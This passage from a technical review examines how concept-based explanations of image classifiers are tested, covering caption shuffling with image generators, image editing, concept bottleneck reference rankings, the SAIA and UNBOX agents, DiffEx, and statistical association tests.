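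Contradictory prompts produce much worse matches than simple ones. Huberman and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well pictures from the generator FLUX matched their prompts, on a scale from 20 to 100. The average was 93.5 for simple prompts, 57.2 for 40 prompts written to contain contextual contradictions, and 44.3 for 100 especially difficult prompts from a collection of prompts that defy common sense. Shuffled lists of furniture are rarely that strange, so these figures are better evidence of the problem's cause than of its usual size.

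An association can also be strong enough to make a generator ignore a word. Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, define this in terms of the pictures a generator would produce with and without the word. If A is an object and b a property that the prompt gives it, the generator omits b when

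D(p(x | A, b) ‖ p(x | A)) ≈ 0,

where x is the partly denoised picture and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For example, if pictures from "purple Earth" are distributed like pictures from "Earth", the word "purple" has done nothing. An analyst who adds "bed" to a list that describes a restaurant can ask the same question. If the pictures look the same either way, the shuffle has changed the captions but not the rooms.

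Won and colleagues scored each picture by the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether the picture shows the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3.0 scored 0.866 on one set of general prompts but 0.514 on prompts that gave planets and similar objects the wrong shape. The wrong-shape prompts are extreme cases, because there is only one Earth and nearly every picture of it is round. Feeding the generator an earlier, less processed version of the text during the first denoising steps raised scores on such prompts by up to 19.1 percentage points.

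In *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked attention to property words during denoising. For "a brownish octopus", attention to "brownish" stayed on the animal throughout. When the property was rare, attention to it spread out and weakened sharply in the middle and late steps. They counter this by estimating the noise for both "a hairy octopus" and "an octopus", and adding a multiple of the difference. If the multiple is too large, the octopus itself becomes blurry.

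Newer generators are better at depicting rare combinations. On prompts about relations between unusual objects, a language model scored Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 35.5 out of 100 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 74.0. On prompts that gave one object an unusual property, the scores were 58.5 and 80.0. A current generator might therefore follow odd captions more faithfully than the older one that Jabbour and colleagues adapted, although scores of 74 and 80 still reflect many failures.

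Ordinary pairs can go wrong too. Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Steer Away From Mode Collisions*, start from the prompt "a cat and a dog", which sometimes produces a picture with one animal missing or faint. They suspect that some training photographs show a large cat and a barely visible dog, and that the generator treats such pictures as good matches for both words. Their remedy favours pictures x for which

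p(x | "a cat and a dog") / [p(x | "a cat") p(x | "a dog")]

is high, and so steers away from pictures that would suit one animal alone. The remedy reduced the number of missing objects, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

Long lists of unrelated objects are also unlike most training captions. *DOS* (2025) reports that over 63% of the captions in one collection contained fewer than three noun phrases, and that objects with different typical backgrounds seldom shared a caption. *MMDT* (2025) uses co-occurrence counts from COCO to choose test prompts for the same reason. It finds that when a prompt names one object from a frequent pair, such as a surfboard and a beach, the generator tends to add the other. The generator also has trouble drawing rare pairs together, such as an apple and a traffic light.

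An analyst can measure these associations directly. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, replace a word in the prompt with a blank and count how often the object it named still appears. For couches, the analyst would generate rooms from captions that don't list a couch, half of which mention a television. If couches appear in 30% of the rooms with a television in the caption and 5% of the others, mentioning a television makes the generator more likely to draw a couch. Adding "no couch" to the caption would not reliably keep couches out, as explained earlier, although the proprietary generators that Huang and colleagues tested drew a ruled-out object in at most 12% of pictures.

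### What the concept classifier misses

A shuffle can pass the test even when the generator also changes something that is not on the list. Suppose the generator makes rooms with televisions dimly lit, because people often watch television in the evening. The classifier under study ignores televisions and recognises living rooms by their dim light. Shuffling the televisions moves the dim light to other rooms, so performance falls and the analyst wrongly concludes that the classifier relies on televisions. The shuffle still passes because the concept classifier finds every couch, bed and chair where the captions put them.

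This matters more for ordinary networks than for the concept bottleneck models used in most of the experiments, where lighting can affect the answer only by changing the concept scores. Jabbour and colleagues also explained three ordinary networks, which have no concept layer, and argue that the earlier checks still apply because the data are the same. The checks do apply to the listed objects, but an ordinary network can also respond directly to the lighting, which no check on objects can rule out.

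The AUROC can also miss changes to listed objects. If adding a television pushes the couch to the edge of the picture, the concept classifier may still rank rooms with couches above rooms without them, but the scores of an image classifier that responds mainly to large couches would change.

A longer list of concepts helps a little. Jabbour and colleagues trained their COCO concept classifier on all 80 labelled objects, so an analyst could check the 65 that weren't shuffled. Some unlisted properties are easy to measure without a trained model, but the analyst has to think of them first. For instance, comparing the average brightness of generated rooms with and without televisions would reveal the dim light.

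A more awkward problem is that the generator and the concept classifier learned from the same photographs. If couches nearly always face televisions in those photographs, the generator may draw only a vague shape opposite a television, and the concept classifier may accept it as a couch because of its position. Conversely, the generator may draw a good couch in a room without a television, and the concept classifier may miss it, which would look as if independent permutation had failed.

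Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how much recognition models depend on an object's usual neighbours. They first scored how typical each pair of COCO objects is, using

log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / (−log p(a, b)),

where p(a) is the share of photographs that contain object a, and p(a, b) the share that contain both objects. The score is positive for objects that occur together more often than chance, such as a toaster and a microwave, and negative for pairs such as a toaster and a car. For the couches and televisions in the worked example it is 0.74, and shuffling either one brings it down to 0.

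Gairola and colleagues then tested five types of model, including CLIP-style and large multimodal models, on real photographs of the same kinds of object among typical and atypical neighbours. The models scored 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower with atypical neighbours. The gap was smaller for larger models, but more training data did not narrow it. So although a concept classifier trained on other photographs would make fewer of the generator's particular mistakes, it would probably still depend on context.

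They also had to generate unusual scenes themselves and used several models to check them. In early trials, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large cropped objects and added unrequested clutter. The final benchmark kept 44.6% of the generated scenes, although some of the others were dropped only to make the groups equal in size.

Discarding failed pictures in this way is risky when captions have been shuffled. Pictures of couches without televisions fail more often than pictures of couches with them, so discarding the failures would restore some of the correlation that the shuffle was meant to break. Generating a new picture from the same caption is safer. With up to three attempts allowed, Gairola and colleagues' checker found 95.9% of the intended objects, up from 89.5%.

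### Editing a photograph instead

An analyst could also edit one thing in each photograph and leave the rest alone. To shuffle televisions, the analyst would use an image editor to remove the television from some photographs and add one to others. The couch, wallpaper and light would stay as photographed, so editing would also reduce the gap in image quality discussed earlier. Jabbour and colleagues see their method as an application of text-based editing and expect advances in such editing to improve it.

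Researchers already use edited X-rays to test classifiers. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained a model called RadCF to show how a patient's X-ray would have looked if one thing had been different. They report that the altered X-rays can reveal when a medical classifier has learned a shortcut and help correct the classifier.

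However, image editors also make changes that the instructions don't call for. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) compares photographs pixel by pixel before and after editing. In its examples, the editor Qwen-Image-Edit altered a fox and a woman's appearance although the instructions concerned other parts of the picture. One existing method for protecting the rest of the picture lowered the editor's score for following instructions by 3.49 points. When removing a television, that could mean fewer unintended changes to the room but a television that is still half visible. The paper's own method, which works out where the edit belongs and concentrates the changes there, avoided this loss.

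Restricting an edit to one region works for a television but not for age, which has no region of its own. X-ray editors also change attributes they were not meant to change. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows one X-ray to which four existing methods added edema (excess fluid in the lungs). Three of them changed the patient's apparent race, and the fourth changed the apparent age. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) found across a test collection that changing a disease finding also shifted race and sex, because the guidance amplified every attribute at once. Guiding the edited attribute separately from the others reduced these shifts and changed the finding at least as well.

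For some pairs of properties, it isn't obvious which changes count as unintended. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) assumes that age can cause pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and that both affect lung volume. If so, an edit that makes a patient older should sometimes add fluid, but an edit that adds fluid should leave age alone. An approach that ignored the direction of these links failed to leave age alone. When it changed another variable, its error in age was about two and a half to three times as large as that of the other two approaches.

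Permutation importance requires the fluid to stay the same even when the patient is made older. An editor that accurately shows how a patient would age would therefore be the wrong tool for isolating a classifier's direct reliance on age.

Studies of editing also score side effects. *CASL* (2026) divides the average change in the target attribute by the average change in all the others, as measured by classifiers. A high ratio is meant to indicate a precise edit, but averaging can hide a large change in a single attribute. Suppose two edits each change the television score by 4, and there are 14 other objects. The first also removes the couch, which changes its score by 4.2, and leaves the other 13 alone, so the average side effect is 0.3 and the ratio is 13.3. The second shifts all 14 scores by a harmless 0.5, so its ratio is only 8, even though it removes nothing. Jabbour and colleagues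 avoid this problem by reporting the change for each concept separately.

Other studies have a model compare each picture before and after the edit. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) has the model list the requested changes that are missing and, separately, the visible changes that nobody requested. The two lists correspond to the two halves of the test for independent permutation. The checklist in *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) includes lighting, colour and texture, and penalises any visible change outside the edited area, however small. *GEditBench v2* (2026) asks which of two edits better preserved the rest of the picture. This helps in choosing an editor but does not show that either edit is good enough.

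Comparing an image with the original photograph can reveal dim light that a list of objects would miss. A room generated from a shuffled caption has no original to compare with, because its wallpaper and lighting can change with every run.

Shuffling a rare concept changes fewer values than shuffling a common one, so fewer photographs need editing. If the editor leaves faint traces that disturb the classifier, common concepts will look more important than rare ones. The analyst can reduce this bias by having the editor redraw every photograph, even those whose concepts stay the same, and measuring the drop from a baseline of redrawn photographs.

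## How well the rankings recover a classifier's known reliance

A ranking can be wrong even if the pictures behind it pass every check. If caption shuffling ranks tables first and chairs second for a room classifier, the result looks sensible whether or not the classifier uses tables, because people expect tables in dining rooms. To test the method, researchers need a classifier whose reliance on each concept they already know. They can then score the explanation against a reference ranking, the order of importance that follows from how the classifier was built.

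### Building a reference ranking

A concept bottleneck model suits this purpose because it computes its answer from a short list of concept scores with weights that its builders can read. The weights alone don't give the order of importance. In the room classifier described earlier, the "dining room" score is 0.6 × chair + 1.2 × table − 2 × bed. The bed weight is the largest in magnitude, but if only one photograph in a hundred contains a bed, it seldom affects the score.

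Jabbour and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the standard deviation of the concept's predicted values, which measures how much those values vary across the photographs. Suppose half of the photographs contain a chair, a fifth contain a table and 1% contain a bed. If the model predicts all three correctly, the standard deviations are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the products are 0.30, 0.48 and −0.20. The product for beds is negative because beds count against a dining room. The reference ranking uses absolute values, so its order is table, chair, bed.

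They then plot each concept's measured importance against its reference value, for all the classifiers in an experiment, and calculate Pearson's correlation. The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if they show no straight-line trend.

Even a perfect shuffle would score below 1 on this test. In a weighted sum, giving a picture another picture's value for concept j changes the score by wⱼ(x′ − x), where wⱼ is the weight and x and x′ are the old and new values. The average square of that change is

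2wⱼ²σⱼ²,

where σⱼ is the standard deviation. A concept with twice the reference value of another therefore disturbs the scores four times as much by this measure. The AUROC adds a bend of its own, because it stops falling near 0.5, when the classifier has nothing useful left. The points would follow a curve even if every drop were exactly right.

Jabbour and colleagues avoid this problem with a second reference. They run the real pictures through the bottleneck, shuffle one column of concept scores and record the drop in AUROC. This is ordinary permutation importance on a table, with no captions and no generator, so any disagreement with caption shuffling comes mostly from the generated pictures. Both references require access to the classifier's internals, so an outsider could not compute either for a proprietary network.

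### From coloured shapes to ordinary scenes

The easiest experiment used drawings that could contain a circle and a rectangle in each of three colours. For each of 100 tasks, a program gave each of the six shapes a random weight between 0 and 1, added up the weights of the shapes in each drawing, and labelled drawings with totals above the median as positive. A drawing with a red circle (0.9) and a green rectangle (0.2) would score 1.1. Each classifier applied the same weights to a network's predictions of which shapes were present, so Jabbour and colleagues knew almost exactly how much it relied on each shape.

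The next experiment uses the 15 single-object classifiers described earlier, which separate homes and hotels from other places in COCO photographs. Each classifier learned a weight for each of 15 objects. If every home or hotel in a classifier's training photographs had a couch and no other place did, the classifier could do well by giving nearly all the weight to the couch.

The hardest test uses six ordinary scene classifiers. They have the same 15-object bottleneck but learned from the whole training set, with no object planted as a shortcut. Their labels, such as "workplace" and "transportation", came from a network trained on Places365, so the classifiers learned to reproduce another network's judgments.

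The table gives the correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifiers | Reference | Caption shuffling | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for shapes | Weights | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.93) | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.76) | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) |
| 100 for shapes | Bottleneck shuffle | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.98) | 0.72 (0.68 to 0.76) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) |
| 15 with a planted object | Weights | 0.73 (0.59 to 0.83) | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.30) | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.03) |
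| 15 with a planted object | Bottleneck shuffle | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.95) | 0.19 (0.03 to 0.35) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.10) |
| 6 ordinary | Weights | 0.35 (−0.05 to 0.66) | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.52) | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.50) |
| 6 ordinary | Bottleneck shuffle | 0.49 (−0.01 to 0.79) | 0.30 (0.04 to 0.53) | 0.17 (−0.18 to 0.50) |

On the shapes, caption shuffling agrees almost perfectly with the bottleneck shuffle. The lower figure of 0.92 therefore seems to come mainly from the difference between weights and drops in AUROC, not from faults in the pictures. This is strong evidence that the method works when a generator can draw the concepts and the concepts are independent. But the hundred classifiers differ only in their weights and share one generator, so testing them is more like running one thorough test than a hundred separate ones.

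In the result for the 15 planted objects, a high correlation mostly means that the method found the planted object. Suppose the reference value is 1 for the couch and 0 for the other 14 objects, and an explanation gives the couch a drop of 0.40 and the others random drops between 0 and 0.05. The correlation would be about 0.99, although the explanation has no information about the order of the other 14. Finding the planted object is still useful, because hidden reliance on one object is the kind of fault people most want to catch, and neither LIME nor Grad-CAM found it reliably.

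For the ordinary classifiers, the evidence is weak. The interval for caption shuffling includes zero, while LIME's stays just above it, and the two overlap so much that the data do not establish which method is better. Six classifiers with 15 concepts each give 90 points. If those points were independent, a correlation of 0.35 would normally have an interval of about 0.15 to 0.52. The published interval is much wider, perhaps because a few concepts with unusually large weights or drops largely determine the correlation.

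The figure of 0.35 also pools all six classifiers, including the three that failed the check on generated images. Under the method's own rules, an analyst should not trust the rankings for those three, and we can't tell from the pooled figure whether the other three did better. Jabbour and colleagues point to the generator as the cause of the low agreement. From the shapes to the ordinary scenes, agreement with the bottleneck shuffle falls from 0.98 to 0.90 to 0.49, and agreement with the weights also falls.

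Caption shuffling looks better on two other scores. One counts how many of the k most important concepts in the reference also appear in the explanation's top k, for every possible k. The other divides the concepts into important and unimportant at various cut-offs and measures how well the explanation separates them. Caption shuffling matched or beat both heatmap methods at every cut-off for the shapes, and beat them at most cut-offs for both sets of scene classifiers. But with only six ordinary classifiers, these scores are also limited by the small sample.

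### Whether the heatmaps had a fair chance

Grad-CAM and LIME explain one picture at a time and do not rank concepts, so Jabbour and colleagues had to convert these explanations into rankings. They turned each explanation into a binary mask and measured its overlap with each object in the picture, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. They then ranked the objects by their average overlap across all the pictures.

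For Grad-CAM, Jabbour and colleagues set the cut-off at the lowest value above zero, so the faintest mark counted as much as the strongest. Suppose the marks cover 60% of a photograph, and a bed and a remote control both lie wholly inside the marked area. If the bed fills 30% of the photograph, its overlap is 30/60, or 0.50. If the remote control fills 1%, its overlap is 1/60, or about 0.02. The bed would rank far above the remote control even if Grad-CAM's strongest marks were all on the remote control and the classifier used nothing else.

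LIME's masks consisted of five patches. If a classifier relies on one small object, some of those patches will probably cover things it doesn't use. Heatmaps also have no natural way to mark a missing object, although a classifier may reject a room because it has no couch. Shuffling captions removes couches from some rooms and adds them to others, so it measures the effect of both their presence and their absence.

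In other respects the comparison favoured the heatmaps. They were computed on real pictures, while caption shuffling used generated ones. The heatmap methods could also use exact outlines of every object, which most collections of photographs lack. LIME reached 0.73 on the shapes after the same conversion, so measuring overlap can sometimes work.

A fairer way to turn heatmaps into concept rankings would keep the strength of the marks, as Elisha and colleagues do by adding up the contributions inside a concept's region. Grad-CAM might do much better that way, at least on the shapes, where its correlation of 0.08 is suspiciously low for a method that uses the network's internals. Jabbour and colleagues showed only that caption shuffling beats one rather crude way of ranking concepts from heatmaps.

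### Networks without a concept layer

Concept bottleneck models make a reference ranking possible, but they also make the test easier. Apart from information that leaks into the concept scores, such a model can base its answer only on its listed concepts, so the analyst's list is complete from the start. An ordinary network might respond to features missing from the captions, such as chandeliers, lighting or vertical lines.

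To test the method on ordinary networks, Jabbour and colleagues trained classifiers for homes and hotels end to end, using the same photographs with planted objects. They show the rankings for three of these classifiers, chosen at random. In all three, the planted object had a significantly larger drop than any other object. Random guessing would put the right object first in all three with probability (1/15)³, or 1 in 3,375.

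These networks have no readable weights on concepts, so there was no reference ranking for the objects below the first. Even the first place is slightly uncertain, because the selected photographs encouraged the networks to use the planted object but did not force them to. The evidence that caption shuffling works on ordinary networks is therefore that it correctly ranked the planted object first in three cases. This evidence does not cover ordinary networks trained on ordinary data, which most analysts want to explain.

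### Body mass index, age and sex in chest X-rays

The three pneumonia classifiers described earlier are also concept bottleneck models, but each tests reliance on a single characteristic, not a full ranking. Jabbour and colleagues selected each classifier's training X-rays so that the pneumonia label coincided with body mass index (BMI), age or sex. The table gives each classifier's AUROC before and after they shuffled that characteristic.

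| Planted characteristic | Real X-rays | Generated, original captions | Generated, shuffled captions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Age | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Sex | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

All three drops are far larger than the uncertainty in the figures. Once the captions assign sex at random, the third classifier does barely better than guessing, so it relied almost entirely on sex. The first classifier keeps more of its performance. It may use some real signs of disease, or the generator may not have fully changed the patient's build because the rest of the report still described the original patient.

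The rows for BMI and age may be swapped, since the supplement gives their figures the other way round. The supplement's version is more plausible because the pneumonia classifiers get their information from the concept classifier's predictions, and that classifier detects age (0.98) better than BMI (0.94 or 0.95). If the supplement is right, the fall to 0.70 is for age and the fall to 0.59 is for BMI, but both drops are large either way.

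The X-ray experiment lacks a control that the photograph experiment had. When the planted object was a couch, shuffling the other 14 objects tested whether shuffling alone lowers performance. The published X-ray figures only show the effect of shuffling each classifier's own planted characteristic. Shuffling sex for the age classifier would be a simple control to add. If that classifier's AUROC also fell sharply, the cause might be X-rays distorted by contradictory captions rather than reliance on sex.

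Jabbour and colleagues suggest that developers could use the method to catch unwanted reliance before deploying a classifier. In this experiment, though, the researchers already knew which characteristic to shuffle.

### An agent that proposes the concepts

A program can also search for concepts that nobody has listed. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can also read images. Given a classifier and a label such as "suit", SAIA tries to describe what the classifier relies on beyond the suit itself.

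SAIA writes and runs short programs that can retrieve the highest-scoring real photographs, generate new pictures, edit existing ones and record the classifier's scores. After each experiment, the language model revises its list of possible explanations. When one explanation seems to hold up, SAIA stops and reports it.

A second stage tests the report. Another copy of the language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the explanation is right, and ten for pictures that should score low. All twenty pictures should contain the object, but only the first ten should contain the suspected attribute. An image generator draws them and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA gets the results and starts another round of experiments. It can do this up to ten times but usually finishes in two to four rounds. A full run of ten rounds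 costs about $3.

In one example, SAIA first concluded that a suit classifier relied on corporate settings. The test showed that this was wrong, because some pictures of offices scored low and some without offices scored high. SAIA then tried different camera angles and compared men with women, and concluded that the classifier preferred suits worn by men, which was the dependency Li and colleagues had planted.

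#### The 130 planted dependencies

To score SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known dependencies of 18 types. They include the colour or material of an object, its setting, and the age or gender of the person using it. Each model combines two existing networks. One gives a score O(x) for an object such as a bird in picture x, and the other checks for an attribute such as a beach. A poster by Li and colleagues gives the rule most clearly. If there is a bird, the final score is

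O(x) on a beach, and (1 − α)O(x) anywhere else,

where α sets the strength of the dependency. If there is no bird, the score is a random number between 0 and 0.1. For a bird with a score of 0.80, a weak dependency (α = 0.5) gives 0.40 away from the beach. A strong one (α = 0.9) gives 0.08, about the same as a picture with no bird at all.

Li and colleagues wrote the dependency into the model, so, as with a concept bottleneck model, it is certain but also cleaner than anything a network is likely to learn by itself. The range of attributes is much wider than in the caption-shuffling tests, which used only shapes, common objects and three patient characteristics.

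Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. The first describes what the highest-scoring photographs have in common and runs no experiments. The second, based on an earlier agent called MAIA, runs experiments but never tests its conclusion. The third runs ten copies of that agent and keeps the best answer.

Their main measure resembles SAIA's own test. It uses an explanation to predict which of twenty new pictures will score high. The result is the fraction of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5. SAIA's average rose over successive rounds for both strong and weak dependencies. It ended above all three alternatives and close to the score of a correct description written by the researchers.

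This measure favours SAIA somewhat, because SAIA keeps revising until it does well on nearly the same test. The comparison with ten agents partly addresses this bias, since Li and colleagues also used this measure to choose the best of the ten, and SAIA still scored higher. A more independent test used GPT-4 to judge which of two explanations was closer to the planted dependency. For strong dependencies, GPT-4 chose SAIA's explanation between 59% and 62% of the time, depending on the alternative, which is a modest advantage over an even split.

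Ten further models depended on two attributes. Five required both, for example, that a bench be wooden and on a beach, and SAIA identified both in four of these models. The other five gave a full score if either attribute was present. Of these, SAIA found both attributes in one model, one attribute in another, and neither in three. For a model that gave a full score to benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches in natural settings. The agent without self-testing did not find both attributes in any of the ten models.

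The either-or case is hard because either concept is enough on its own. For example, moving a wooden bench off the beach leaves the score unchanged because the wood is still there. An experiment that changes one concept at a time can therefore make both concepts look less important than they are, and the same problem affects caption shuffling.

SAIA also depends on an image generator. Its usual generator drew a man almost every time the prompt was "a person wearing a tie", so a tie detector that scored men higher gave high scores to nearly every test picture. SAIA still found this bias but needed more rounds. In another test, Li and colleagues blanked out half of SAIA's prompts, so the generator returned unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of those trials and then changed its approach or ignored the pictures. Caption shuffling has no such step, so it averages over whatever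 the generator draws unless the separate checks reveal a fault.

#### CLIP and a driving system's detector

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on two widely used models. It reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. The other model, a version of the YOLOv8 object detector trained for self-driving cars, scored pedestrians higher near crosswalks and cyclists higher when seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

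Nobody planted these dependencies, so there was no correct answer to compare them with. Li and colleagues instead collected real photographs with and without each attribute and compared the average scores. CLIP and YOLOv8 scores are on different scales, so figures are comparable only within the same model.

| Model and object | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
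|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

Every difference has the same direction in real photographs as in generated ones, which supports SAIA's descriptions, but the sizes match poorly. For wine glasses, the difference shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01, which may be chance, while for cyclists it grows from 0.03 to 0.15.

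The attributes alone may not explain the larger differences in real photographs. Pedestrians away from crosswalks may also be farther from the camera or partly hidden, and a detector would score them lower for those reasons. An ideal edit would change only the attribute, but choosing photographs by attribute lets other things vary too. On this evidence, generated pictures are better for showing that a model responds to an attribute than for measuring how strongly it responds.

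SAIA describes the attribute in a sentence but doesn't estimate how much performance depends on it across a collection. Caption shuffling gives such an estimate but needs a list of concepts, which an analyst could extend using SAIA. If SAIA reported that a dining-room classifier responds to chandeliers, the analyst could add chandeliers to the list and shuffle them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and a current model would probably propose better explanations from the same experiments.

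### Ranking a long list by editing photographs

DiffEx falls between the two approaches because it produces a ranking, as caption shuffling does, but a model writes the list of concepts. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025) show a vision-language model a few pictures from a field, such as faces or birds, and the model returns a tree of attributes. For faces, one branch runs from facial hair to beards to particular styles of beard. An image editor then applies an attribute to each of N photographs, and DiffEx compares the classifier's scores before and after the edit.

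The published version and the earlier preprint define the influence of an attribute differently. If f(xᵢ) is the score for photograph i and f(xᵢ′) the score after the edit, the preprint, *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), uses

(1/N) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)|,

while the published paper uses

|(1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ′) − (1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)|.

Suppose adding glasses raises the score by 2 for half of the faces and lowers it by 2 for the rest. The influence is 2 by the preprint's formula and 0 by the published one. The published formula misses attributes whose effect depends on the face. The preprint's formula overstates influence because it includes the effect of any accidental change the editor makes to a face, whichever way that change moves the score.

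Making the edits to test every attribute would take too long, so DiffEx starts with broad groups and keeps only those with the most influence. It then tests their subtypes and keeps a subtype only if it has more influence than its parent. But if "facial hair" as a whole barely affects an age classifier, DiffEx never tests a style of beard that might affect it strongly.

Some of the results point to likely faults in the classifiers. Adding a collar made a classifier of cats and dogs more likely to predict "dog", probably because more of the dogs in its training photographs wore collars. DiffEx also tests combinations of concepts. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone hardly affected an age classifier's score, but changing both shifted it strongly towards "young". A ranking made by shuffling one concept at a time would place both concepts near the bottom.

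Kazimi and colleagues asked people to pick out the attribute that an explanation of a bird classifier pointed to. Participants chose correctly 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx (an earlier method based on a different kind of image generator) and 53% with Grad-CAM. These scores measure how easily people can read the explanations. A clear picture of a bird with a changed beak could score well even if the classifier ignored beaks, and only a test with planted dependencies would reveal that.

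People also rated how well the edits left other attributes unchanged, giving an average of about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. Some of the measured influence may therefore come from attributes the editor changed by accident.

### Searching without photographs

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) developed *UNBOX* for classifiers that outsiders can use only through a paid service. SAIA starts from real photographs that score highly and DiffEx edits real photographs, but UNBOX needs no real photographs. It writes a prompt, generates a picture from it and reads the classifier's probability for one class. Two language-model agents then rewrite the prompt to raise that probability.

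The agents get two signals. The trend is the new prompt's probability minus a moving average of the earlier ones, and the intensity is a target probability minus the new one. With an average of 0.30, a new probability of 0.45 and a target of 0.90, the trend is +0.15 and the intensity is 0.45. These values indicate to the agents that the prompt is improving but still needs a large change. UNBOX records the words in high-scoring prompts and returns the best of them as its description of the class.

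Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on ImageNet, on faces and on Waterbirds, a collection of images in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. UNBOX's descriptions exposed misleading associations like this one, and its results were competitive with those of methods that use the classifier's internals.

UNBOX searches for whatever raises a score the most, which can differ from what the classifier relies on in ordinary use. For example, a prompt for a dining room under a dozen chandeliers might reach a probability of 0.99. But if only one in a thousand photographs in a collection contains a chandelier, shuffling chandeliers would hardly change the classifier's accuracy on that collection.

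## What a drop in performance shows about the classifier

An analyst who finds a large drop for chandeliers may want to report that the classifier "uses chandeliers". That phrase can mean that "dining room" scores tend to be higher for photographs with chandeliers, that adding a chandelier to a room raises its score, or that performance falls when chandeliers appear in the wrong rooms. Caption shuffling directly measures only the last of these, and each claim can be true when another is false.

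### Scores that go with a concept

The simplest measure of association is the average score of the pictures with a concept minus the average score of the pictures without it:

E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0],

where f(I) is the classifier's score for image I, and C is 1 if the image contains the concept. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give an example of how this can mislead. Cars and bicycles often appear in the same street photographs. A bicycle classifier will therefore give higher average scores to photographs with cars, even if deleting every car would leave its scores unchanged.

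A more careful approach asks whether a concept is still associated with the score once the other concepts are known. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, define two tests. If Ŷ is the classifier's score and Z_j the amount of concept j in the image, the marginal test looks for evidence against

Ŷ ⊥ Z_j,

which means that the score and the concept are independent. The conditional test looks for evidence against

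Ŷ ⊥ Z_j | Z_−j,

which means that they are independent once all the other concepts, Z_−j, are known. For example, a classifier's "dog" scores may be higher for photographs with sticks, because dogs often carry them. The word "stick" would then pass the marginal test as important. But if "tail" and "paws" already account for the scores, it would not pass the conditional one.

Both tests work by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the score and the concept are related. For the marginal test, the program takes two images and swaps their concept values. If the score and the concept are independent, the swapped pairs look like the real ones and the gambler can't expect to profit. Otherwise, the gambler can learn from earlier images to tell them apart. After round t, the wealth is

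K_t = K_{t−1}(1 + v_t κ_t),

where v_t is the stake and κ_t the payoff. A stake of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.4 multiply the wealth by 1.2, so 17 such rounds would take it past 20. At that point the program declares an association, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Concepts that reach 20 sooner rank higher. The conditional test replaces the swap with a value drawn from images that are similar in their other concepts, much as conditional permutation does.

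Teneggi and Sulam tried the tests on a network that counts coloured digits in pictures. They made the number of red threes in each picture depend on the numbers of green fives and orange threes. When a picture contained an orange three, a version of the test for single pictures nearly always identified green fives as important to the predicted number of red threes. Grad-CAM's heatmaps marked only the red threes, which Teneggi and Sulam consider a weakness of heatmaps.

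The heatmaps may well have correctly shown how the network counts. Someone who saw only the other digits could guess the number of red threes correctly at most 90% of the time, and the network was more than 99% accurate, so it must have used the red threes themselves. Its output varied with the green fives because the true number of red threes varied with them. The test doesn't show that adding a green five to a picture would change the network's count.

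Association and sensitivity can differ even in a very simple classifier. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of activations with weights w, moving the activations along a concept vector c changes the score in proportion to w · c. Teneggi and Sulam prove that, with three or more activations, neither w · c = 0 nor statistical independence between the score and the concept implies the other.

Suppose the activations always lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The axes for the first and second activations are at right angles, but the two activations are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second has to be 0. Independence doesn't imply right angles either. Let U and V be independent coin flips, let the first two activations be U and V − U, and let the score equal the first activation, U. The concept vector (1, 1) adds the two activations, which gives V. The score and the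 concept are then independent, yet moving the activations along the concept vector raises the score.

### Changing the concept

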